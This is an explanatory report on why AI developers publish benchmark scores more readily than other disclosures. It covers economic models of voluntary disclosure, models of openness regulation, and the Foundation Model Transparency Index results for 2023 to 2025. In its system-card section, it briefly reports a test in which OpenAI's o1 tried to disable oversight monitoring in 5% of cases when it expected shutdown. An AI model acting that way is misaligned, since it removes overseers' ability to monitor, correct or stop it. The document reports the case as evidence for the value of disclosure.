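# Incentives for AI Developers to Be Transparent as Well as Score High on Benchmarks, and What Regulation Can Do

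## What AI developers disclose and how their models are scored

AI transparency means giving outsiders information about a model or the company that built it. Nearly all developers publish test scores that compare their models with those of rivals. Far fewer explain what data went into a model, how they ran the tests, or what happened once people began using it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the main models of 13 companies. Twelve published results of capability tests. Two released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

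### Foundation models and benchmarks

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer a customer's questions about a bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. European Union law calls them general-purpose AI models. The most capable ones are known as frontier models. A foundation model often runs inside another company's product, so people may use one without knowing it.

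One model serves many purposes, so no single use shows how good it is. Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a multiple-choice benchmark, a program compares the model's answers with a key, and the score is the share that match. In a benchmark for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, the model might have to repair a faulty program, and automatic tests then check the repair. The result is usually a percentage too.

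A model that answers 150 of 200 questions correctly scores 75%. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of that score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so a rival at 77% may be no better. Train-test overlap, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies of them in the training data, can mislead a buyer more seriously. If 40 of the 200 questions were in the training data and the model recalls all 40 answers, it needs to answer only 110 of the other 160 correctly to score 75%. Its score on unfamiliar questions is then about 69%, which a buyer cannot calculate from the 75% alone.

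Scores also depend on how the developer runs the test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2026), gives the model's results at several levels of reasoning effort, which governs how much text the model writes before it answers, and with different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. In an earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company found that the smaller of two models did about as well as the larger on reasoning tasks once it was allowed to write more text before answering.

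Scores are still convenient. Few buyers can try a dozen models on their own work, and a percentage lets them draw up a shortlist in minutes. Investors, the media and the public rely on published results to decide which models are most useful, according to Wan and colleagues, and companies publish them because they help to sell the product. The first page of the report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a chart comparing the model with its competitors. Developers also use scores to judge their own position. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates from the gap on reasoning benchmarks that the company's larger model is about three to six months behind the leading ones.

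### Four kinds of transparency

A company can disclose some parts of its work and not others, so a claim to be "transparent" means little unless readers know what information the company releases. Four kinds of information come up repeatedly in research and law.

Transparency about inputs covers the data, computing power and human labour behind a model. The criteria that Wan and colleagues use include disclosing the five largest sources of licensed data, the type and amount of hardware, and the pay and location of the workers who write or label training examples. People want this information for different reasons. Bommasani and colleagues note in the California report that an exclusive data licence affects competition, that copyright holders have an interest in whether a developer obtained their consent, and that attackers can plant harmful material in data a developer collects.

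Transparency about tests and risks covers what the developer tested before release, who ran the tests, the results, and what safeguards followed. The case for it is strongest where a model might help someone do serious harm. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that if a company learns its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. Companies publish less about tests and risks than about capabilities. Of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues examined, only four had tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out.

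Transparency about how a model reaches an output is more technical. Some models are interpretable: a person can directly follow the steps from input to output, as with a lender's scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Foundation models are not interpretable in this way, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that have no plain meaning individually. A developer can offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards and which may not match what the model did. Many recent models also write reasoning text, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers choose how much of it users see.

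The last kind concerns a model's use after release: how many people use it and for what, how often the company enforces its rules, and what has gone wrong. Other industries have long collected such information. For example, NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety incidents in American aviation, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. No company in the 2025 index gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

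Individual companies disclose more on some topics than on others. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, met three of the index's five criteria on usage data but none of its nine on computing power. DeepSeek met four of the nine criteria on computing power but none on usage data.

### Who receives the information

Developers can disclose information without publishing it. The California report treats who should receive information as a separate question from what to disclose. It often favours the general public, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms first. Public disclosure reaches the widest audience, but that audience includes competitors and attackers.

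A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that developers that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those with large consumer audiences, and they offer this pressure from customers as one explanation. Ordinary users can do little with a list of data sources when they choose a chatbot.

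Auditors and other outside testers can receive access that the public does not. Outside testing matters because a developer that writes its own tests and reports its own results has a conflict of interest. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". An outside test is more credible if readers know how long the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish.

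Regulators can receive commercially sensitive material in confidence if they can keep it secure. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to give further information to authorities and to the firms that build on their models.

Social media transparency reports show how much the form of a disclosure matters. Companies began publishing them in 2010, and each largely decided what to count and how. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 proposal for similar reports on AI, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues observe that this freedom let platforms report mainly what suited them and made the reports hard to compare. After EU law specified what the reports must contain, X had to disclose that it had at most two content moderators whose primary language was Polish, and at most two for each of several other languages, compared with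 more than 2,000 for English.

### Open weights are not open data

Transparency involves more than releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, though people often confuse the two. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, distinguish three things a developer can release. Open weights allow anyone to run, inspect and modify the finished model. Open data means that the developer publishes all or most of the training data, or pointers precise enough to reconstruct most of it. An open pipeline includes documentation and the code for processing data, training the model and evaluating it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) explains that open-source software comes with the complete blueprint, while open weights are only the finished artifact.

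Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but DeepSeek has disclosed only part of how it trained the model. The technical report gives the equations for the model's architecture and the size of its training data, 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met three, while OLMo 3, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, met 17. None of the 27 open-weight releases in the sample, including DeepSeek's, supplied training code, a sufficient breakdown of the data by subject, or enough detail for an outsider to replicate the data. DeepSeek's earliest releases met six criteria, and each of its last three met one fewer than the release before.

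Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to sort the models and to score them, which explains part of the gap between the open-weight group and fully open models such as OLMo. The low score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not depend on that comparison. A developer can also score high on transparency without releasing its weights. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, kept the weights of its main model closed and had the second-highest score in the 2025 index.

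Zingg and colleagues conclude that even when a developer publishes a model's weights, data and code, users still have to trust its word that the data and code produced those weights. Training the same model twice on the same data generally produces different weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a leading model. Outsiders can at least search open data for benchmark questions, which they cannot do with weights alone.

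### From model cards to system cards

Developers usually disclose information about a model in a document that accompanies it. The practice goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal by a group based mainly at Google, presented at a conference in 2019. At the time, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), people compared models mainly by their performance on a whole test set. An overall score can hide serious failures. If a face-detection system succeeds on 95% of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 65% of 100 darker-skinned ones, its overall score is still 92%. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators went on to demonstrate disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

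Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages with nine sections. It would list the model's developer and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data used to train and test it, and the known ethical concerns. Its main innovation was to break results down by group, including groups defined by a combination of traits, such as age and race. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that describing the training data might not be possible in practice. They expected developers to benefit from cards because potential users could make better-informed choices between models.

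Model cards have spread widely, but many are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists share models, had a card. The median card was about 238 words long.

The original template also suited narrower models. One of its two worked examples was a smile detector, whose intended uses a developer can list in a few lines. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Risk also depends on the product around a model, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the broader idea of a system card to address this. Today, a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model about its tests, risks and safeguards, though some companies still call it a model card.

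A system card can contain findings that no capability score would reveal. OpenAI's card for its o1 model, which the California report quotes, describes a test in which the model had reason to believe that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. In 5% of cases it tried to disable the monitoring. But the developer writes the card and, unless the law requires otherwise, decides what to include and when to publish it. Wan and colleagues found that such documents generally lack essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

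### What a score leaves out

The table sets what a buyer can learn from a typical published score beside what the buyer would need other disclosures to find out.

| What the score tells a buyer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completed | How well the model would do the buyer's own work |
| The model's place among rivals on that test | Whether every model had the same prompts, tools and reasoning effort |
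| A result that the developer chose to publish | Other versions and results that the developer kept back |
| The percentage of correct answers | How many of the questions, or close copies, were in the training data |
| Average performance over the whole test | Higher error rates for particular groups of people or types of task |
| What the model could do when the developer tested it | Its risks and safeguards, and any incidents after release |

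The developer already has, or could collect, most of the information in the right-hand column. Publishing a good score takes little effort once the test is done, and it helps the developer attract sales and investment. Disclosing the other information takes more work and carries the risk that a competitor or litigant will use it, while much of the benefit goes to customers, researchers and the public. Whether a developer chooses to disclose it therefore depends partly on whether buyers or the law can make disclosure worthwhile for the developer.

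## The economics of voluntary disclosure

Economic theory suggests that companies will disclose what they know about their products even when no law requires it, but the theory depends on assumptions that the AI market mostly does not meet. In the theory, buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, so every seller except the worst gains by disclosing, a process economists call unravelling. If unravelling worked for AI, developers would already publish their train-test overlap and the results of their risk tests, and regulators would only need to punish false statements.

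### Why buyers should distrust silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows the number. The seller may label the box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so the best policy is to state the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitors to stand out from.

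In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith explains the process using student grades, and the same reasoning applies to products. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and that at first only sellers above 90 disclose. The silent sellers average 45, so buyers pay them 45. Every seller between 45 and 90 then does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average among silent sellers falls to 22.5, and sellers above 22.5 disclose too. This continues until only a seller with a quality of zero has no reason to disclose.

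Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product but cannot misreport any. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. It adds nothing if sellers can make a statement for free and buyers can check it for free, as with the weight of a diamond. But nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a patient might need years of medical training to follow a proper account of the doctor's research. Claims about AI models have both problems. "Our model is safe" is too vague to check, while a statement that the training data contained no benchmark questions is precise but of little use to a buyer who cannot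 search the data.

Grossman also considered products whose quality buyers cannot verify but whose failures they can see. The seller can then offer a warranty, and buyers should be suspicious of anything less than a full one. Grossman assumed that the chance of failure depends only on the product's quality. A foundation model's errors also depend on what users ask of it and how another company has built it into a product, so a full warranty would make the developer pay for failures caused by other people's choices.

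### When disclosure has a cost

Suppose that disclosure costs a seller an amount c, and call the lowest quality at which a seller discloses t. Everyone below t is silent. Their average quality is t/2, so that is what buyers pay for a silent seller's product. A seller whose quality is exactly t receives t by disclosing, less the cost, and must be indifferent between the two choices:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

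If the disclosure cost c is 20, every seller whose product is worth less than 40 stays silent, and silent products sell for 20. A seller whose product is worth 35 would have only 15 left after paying to disclose, so it stays silent even though buyers undervalue its product. If c reaches 50, no seller discloses.

Now suppose only half the buyers read disclosures. The others pay the same price whether or not the seller discloses, so disclosure raises the average price by only half as much as before. The condition becomes 0.5 × (t − t/2) = c, which gives t = 2c/0.5. With c still at 20, every seller below 80 stays silent. If fewer than 40% of buyers read disclosures, nobody discloses. A developer with a good safety record can therefore gain less from documenting it than the documentation costs.

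Sellers as a group do not profit from disclosure here. In the first case, with c at 20 and every buyer reading, the 40% of sellers who stay silent receive 20 each and the other 60% receive 70 on average. The average price across all sellers is 50, the same as if nobody had disclosed, but disclosure has cost them an average of 12 each. An industry may therefore welcome a norm of silence, though its better companies have a reason to break it. The calculation leaves out the benefits to buyers and the public when buyers choose better or safer products.

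### What disclosure costs an AI developer

Smith credits this version of the model to Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983). The variable c can stand for either of two costs that AI developers face. One is the expense of producing and checking information. The other is a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when rivals, litigants or attackers use what it has disclosed.

The best-known concern about disclosure is that it could help rivals. Smith points out that a company's incentive to disclose good news depends on how the news affects competitors. Revealing a technical lead may discourage them, while revealing strong demand for a product they all sell may encourage them to expand. A high benchmark score shows that a developer has a lead without showing rivals how to copy it. But a description of how the developer chose and filtered its training data could help them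 catch up, which is the basis of xAI's trade-secret claim against a California disclosure law. Companies in other industries behave as though this risk is real. Smith cites research showing that they frequently redact contracts they have to include in filings with the US securities regulator.

Smith notes that the simple model is often criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure is the same for every seller. The best developers probably have the most to lose, since their methods are the most worth copying. Smith describes work by Alfred Wagenhofer (1990) in which a company may disclose only moderately good news, because very good news would provoke a harmful response from someone else. If AI developers behave this way, silence about training methods is a poor guide to a model's quality.

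Disclosure can also expose developers to copyright suits, because a list of training sources can give rights holders evidence that they would otherwise struggle to obtain. The risk is greatest for developers that used material without permission, so outsiders may well be able to infer something about a developer's legal position from its silence. But many buyers care more about how well the model works.

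Some disclosures create security risks. An attacker who knows exactly which websites a developer collects data from has a better idea where to plant harmful material, and a detailed account of safeguards can help people get around them. These risks depend on the level of detail, and a developer can report how often its safeguards failed in a test without publishing the prompts that defeated them.

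Disclosure can also delay a release, because staff have to write the documents and lawyers have to review them. A delay of a few weeks matters to a company whose new model may lead the rankings only until a rival's next release.

A regulator has reason to treat these costs differently, because disclosure that is expensive for a developer is not necessarily bad for society. When a rival learns from a disclosure, the developer loses but the rival and its customers gain. Damages in a copyright case move money from the developer to the rights holder. A successful attack, by contrast, harms the public as well as the developer.

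### Missing tests and selective reports

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent company has bad results or no results. Ronald Dye modelled this problem in 1985, and it stops unravelling even when disclosure is free. In Smith's presentation, a seller has no information with probability p and cannot prove it. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lowest quality that an informed seller discloses satisfies

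p(t − 50) + (1 − p)t²/200 = 0.

If half the sellers have no information, t is about 41. Buyers pay about 41 for a silent seller's product because silent sellers include both uninformed sellers, whose products average 50, and informed sellers hiding results that average about 21. If only a fifth of sellers have no information, t falls to about 31.

Most developers in the 2025 transparency index did not report pre-release risk tests when their models came out, and outsiders could not always tell whether they had run any and withheld the results. A developer that expects bad results may prefer not to run a test if no rule requires it. A rule that made every developer run a particular test would remove the excuse of having no results, which would put pressure on developers to publish even if the rule did not require it.

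Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has ten test results of 10, 20, 30, up to 100, and buyers will read three. The best three average 90, while all ten average 55. Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts exist and assumes that each missing one is no better than the worst reported, so the selection does not mislead them, but buyers of AI models seldom know how many tests a developer ran.

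### Whether people read silence as bad news

Even when disclosure is free and truthful, unravelling fails if buyers think too well of silent sellers. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) explains that unravelling requires buyers to hold correct beliefs about what sellers leave out and to treat silence with extreme scepticism.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. In each round, a sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the message blank. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see a blank.

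Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Unless they received repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about blank messages, both in their guesses and in their stated beliefs. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. If senders hide only 1 and 2, the number behind a blank message averages 1.5. If a receiver guesses 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it than by reporting it.

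In the earlier example, if all buyers assume that a silent seller's product is of average quality, every seller below 50 stays silent even when disclosure is free. If disclosure costs 20, the cutoff rises to 70.

A company choosing an AI supplier has more money at stake than players in a laboratory, and a professional buyer may be more suspicious. But receivers in the experiment became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the right answer, and a company that buys a model may never find out what its developer left unsaid. In cities that require restaurants to display a hygiene grade, customers don't have to guess at what a restaurant has left unsaid.

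### Effort moves to the measured task

Disclosure also competes for staff time. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks that an employer values, but the employer can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker do more of it and, if the tasks compete for the worker's time, less of the other. For example, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test results may get better results, but its teachers may spend less time on what the test does not cover. If the worker would do some of both tasks without a bonus, the employer can therefore do better with a small bonus or a fixed salary than with a large bonus.

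An AI developer is like the worker, and its customers and investors together are like the employer. These customers and investors can easily compare scores, but few have the expertise and information to judge whether a system card is complete.

Suppose that a team has 100 staff days to divide between raising benchmark scores and documenting its model, and that the benefit from each activity grows with the square root of the days spent on it, so each extra day adds less than the one before. If the market rewards both equally, the team does best to spend 50 days on each. If the reward for scores then doubles, the team does best to spend 80 days on scores and 20 on documentation, even though the reward for documentation has not changed. If documentation brought no reward, the team would do best to spend all 100 days on scores.

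Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of a weaker bonus is hard to apply here, because no single employer decides how strongly the market rewards scores. The alternative is to measure documentation, by law or through a ranking, but developers may then write for the checklist and neglect whatever is not on it. Documentation and high scores conflict only in part, since engineers who keep good records of their data and tests can find faults more easily and may raise scores as a result. However, a developer may have excellent internal records of its training data and still refuse to publish them, a problem that more staff time would not solve.

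### Two models of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) examines how AI developers would respond to rules on openness. It considers a developer that builds a foundation model and a specialist company that adapts it. The developer chooses how open to make the model on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two companies bargain over the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold θ for counting as open source and a penalty p for models below it. The penalty represents the cost of legal duties that open-source models are exempt from.

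Opening the model helps the specialist improve it, but the developer earns less from selling access. Qiu and colleagues find that the developer is indifferent between keeping the model closed and just meeting the threshold when

p = θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − h)α₁].

Here α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after adaptation, δ is the developer's share of the revenue when the model is closed, ε is the gain in reputation from openness, and h is the cost of hosting the model, which an open developer passes to its users. If, for illustration, α₀ = α₁ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and h = 0.01, a threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 0.67, about two-thirds of all the revenue the model earns. The EU caps fines on large developers far lower, at 3% of worldwide turnover.

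If the penalty is too small relative to the openness threshold, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. This leaves both the developer and the specialist worse off, and the model is no more open. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the developer may not release the model at all. A well-chosen rule can benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because the specialist then improves it enough to increase the revenue they share. When the original model is strong, the rule can at most move income from the developer to the specialist. The analysis leaves out safety risks and competition between developers.

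*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies competition between AI developers and finds that requiring full openness can lower total welfare. In the paper's setup, an established developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that builds a product on it. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to make the model. In a second period, a rival offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

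Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, but published tools and technical details also make it cheaper to adapt the rival's. Experience works in the other direction. The more the deployer uses the first model, the better it knows that model, and in the basic version none of this knowledge carries over to the rival's. The deployer stays with the first developer if

k × Q ≥ η,

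where k is the strength of this learning, Q is the deployer's effort in the first period, which also determines how much people use the product, and η is the first developer's openness in that period.

When learning is weak, the developer charges the high fee and opens the model fully, without trying to keep the deployer. With stronger learning, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer. When learning is stronger still, it charges the low fee, because heavy use now will tie the deployer to its model later. A rule requiring full openness removes the reason for the low fee, because the deployer will switch anyway. The developer then charges the high fee while it can, and the deployer invests less in adapting the model. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier adaptation in the second.

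Xu and colleagues illustrate the trap with fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. If k is 0.26, their equations give the following results.

| | Without the rule | With full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Deployer's first-period effort | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Welfare in the first period | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Welfare in the second period | 129.1 | 137.5 |
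| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The rule reduces total welfare by about 3%. With the same fees and costs, it reduces welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the model's range. It raises welfare when k is between about 0.19 and 0.257, and has no effect when k is below 0.19. The trap is possible, so regulators should check for it, but these figures give no reason to expect it in general.

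The trap can disappear if the deployer can use its experience with one model to adapt another, or if the published material does little to help the rival. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed and leave out compliance costs and safety benefits. In the basic version of their model, the rival enters the market whatever the first developer does. When they let the rival decide whether to enter, a full-openness rule in some cases raises welfare by bringing in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out.

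"Openness" in this model means how easily another company can inspect, adapt and integrate the developer's model, including access to weights, software tools and licence terms. A developer can be transparent without providing any of these. A report on safety tests or incidents does little to help a deployer adapt a rival's model, so the openness trap is a weak argument against requiring one. A duty to release weights and training code is much closer to the rule that Xu and colleagues analyse. They note that confidential disclosure to a regulator need not help rivals the way publication does, but they do not show that it would avoid the trap.

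## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

One way to encourage AI companies to disclose more is to score their disclosure, so that buyers can compare it as easily as they compare benchmark results. Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main model. This gives companies a reason to disclose more, provided that customers, investors or journalists care about the scores. The three editions so far give some idea of which companies disclose more in response to a ranking, and for how long.

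### How a company earns points

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and the company's policies.

One upstream indicator is the amount of computation in the final training run. To earn the point, a company must give the amount to at least one significant figure and describe how it measured or estimated it. According to the *IBM Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes with the scores, IBM trained its Granite 3.0 8B model for 832,102 processor-hours at about 6.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per hour, or 5.66 × 10²³ in total. Only IBM and Writer earned this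 point in 2025. Google told the researchers that such a figure could help competitors work out its methods, especially alongside details of the model's architecture and training data.

Another indicator covers the company's largest sources of licensed data. IBM named four suppliers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's sources as "Not disclosed", and OpenAI scored zero on this indicator.

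A company can earn a point without giving a full answer. IBM earned one for disclosing how it pays for licensed data, although it said a contract prevented it from discussing one of the four suppliers. It earned five more by stating that it had used neither its customers' data nor newly commissioned human work to train the model. Those statements are informative, but IBM received one of the points because it hired nobody to write training examples, while a company that does hire people for this normally has to disclose their pay, location and labour protections to earn the same point.

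The researchers have changed how they gather evidence. In 2023 they searched public documents themselves. In 2024 they asked each company to write a report addressing every indicator, and companies could include facts they had never published. In 2025 seven companies wrote reports, and the researchers wrote the other six, using an AI agent to help find relevant documents.

Two researchers score each answer independently and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions. The company sees its draft scores and can dispute them or supply more information. According to Wan and colleagues, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A company can therefore score low because it put little work into its answers or because it is secretive.

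### Scores in the three editions

| Edition | Developers | Average | Lowest | Highest | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 | The developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 | Seven developers; the researchers for the other six |

The researchers announced the latest results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Scores fell most at Mistral, Meta and OpenAI. Nine developers appear in both of the last two editions, and six of them in all three.

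| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | The researchers |

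### How much of the 2025 decline is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the set of companies, the indicators and the method of gathering evidence also changed.

About 11 of the 17 points of the fall come from changes in which companies were scored. Five developers from the 2024 edition, whose scores had averaged about 63, were absent in 2025, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell only 6 points, from 55 to 49.

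Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, reports written by companies scored 54 on average, and those written by the researchers scored 25. A company can report facts that outsiders would struggle to find, such as how it organises its staff. Secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues tested the second possibility with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. The others do seem to disclose less, but the gap is much narrower than on the full index.

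Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the remaining seven companies, the average score fell only slightly, from 56 to 54, but the median fell from 56 to 41. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other five all lost points.

The effect of the changes to the indicators is harder to estimate. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Others became easier to meet. For example, a company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each type. Unless someone scores the 2024 answers under the 2025 rules, nobody can say how much of a company's fall is due to these changes.

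Some companies stopped disclosing specific facts, which is better evidence of retreat. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, along with its computation, energy use and carbon emissions, but it disclosed none of these for its next flagship model. Meta had reported using 16,000 processors of a named type, but for Llama 4 it gave the type and the total hours without the number of processors.

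Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, whereas its report on Llama 2 had described the kinds of harmful request it considered. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how human reviewers and automated systems caught misuse, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. The card for its later o3 model contains much less about enforcement. Wan and colleagues give these as examples of companies disclosing less about newer models than about older ones, but do not count how often this happened.

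Mistral's 37-point fall has several causes. The 2024 edition assessed Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, while the 2025 edition assessed the closed-weight Medium 3. The company also left the researchers to write its report. Even so, its upstream score fell from 15 points to zero.

### What companies disclosed for the first time in 2024

The strongest evidence that a ranking can change behaviour comes from the second edition. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recorded which facts each developer had not published before. On average, developers disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Six companies disclosed how much computation they had used, and four disclosed their energy use. For example, the company Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 processors for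 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

AI21 Labs is the clearest case, because the first two editions assessed the same model against the same indicators. Its score rose from 25 to 75, and new information accounted for roughly half of the 75 points. The company also published its first model card for that model. But Meta and OpenAI, two larger developers whose models also stayed the same, gained only six points and one point respectively. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate.

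Some of the new information was less revealing than the totals suggest. The largest share concerned data labour, and much of that was developers stating that they had not hired outside workers. Of the developers that did use outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed how much those workers earned.

Companies released many of these facts in reports they wrote for the index, so the researchers' request clearly prompted publication. It is less certain whether companies were worried about their rank. Some told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Developers already ranked in 2023 scored only about one point higher than newcomers. By contrast, when researchers repeated an audit of face-recognition systems after a year, the three companies from the first audit had considerably reduced the gaps in accuracy between groups, while two newly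 audited companies had large gaps. For the transparency index, a direct request may have mattered more than an earlier poor result. But all 14 developers had agreed to take part, so the newcomers may have been unusually willing to disclose.

The effect faded in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

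Companies also lost little by refusing to take part. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score, and neither Apple nor Nvidia received one. Buyers who don't notice that a company is missing from a ranking cannot infer anything from its refusal. In 2025 the researchers partly addressed this problem by scoring six important developers that had not submitted reports.

Disclosures also go out of date. A company that has reported one model's energy use must decide whether to do so again for the next, and the index does not oblige it to. By 2025 the commercial stakes were higher, and developers faced continuing copyright litigation. Wan and colleagues connect the withdrawals to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, but the scores do not rule out the simpler explanation that companies lost interest in the index.

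### Companies that sell to businesses

In 2025 the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

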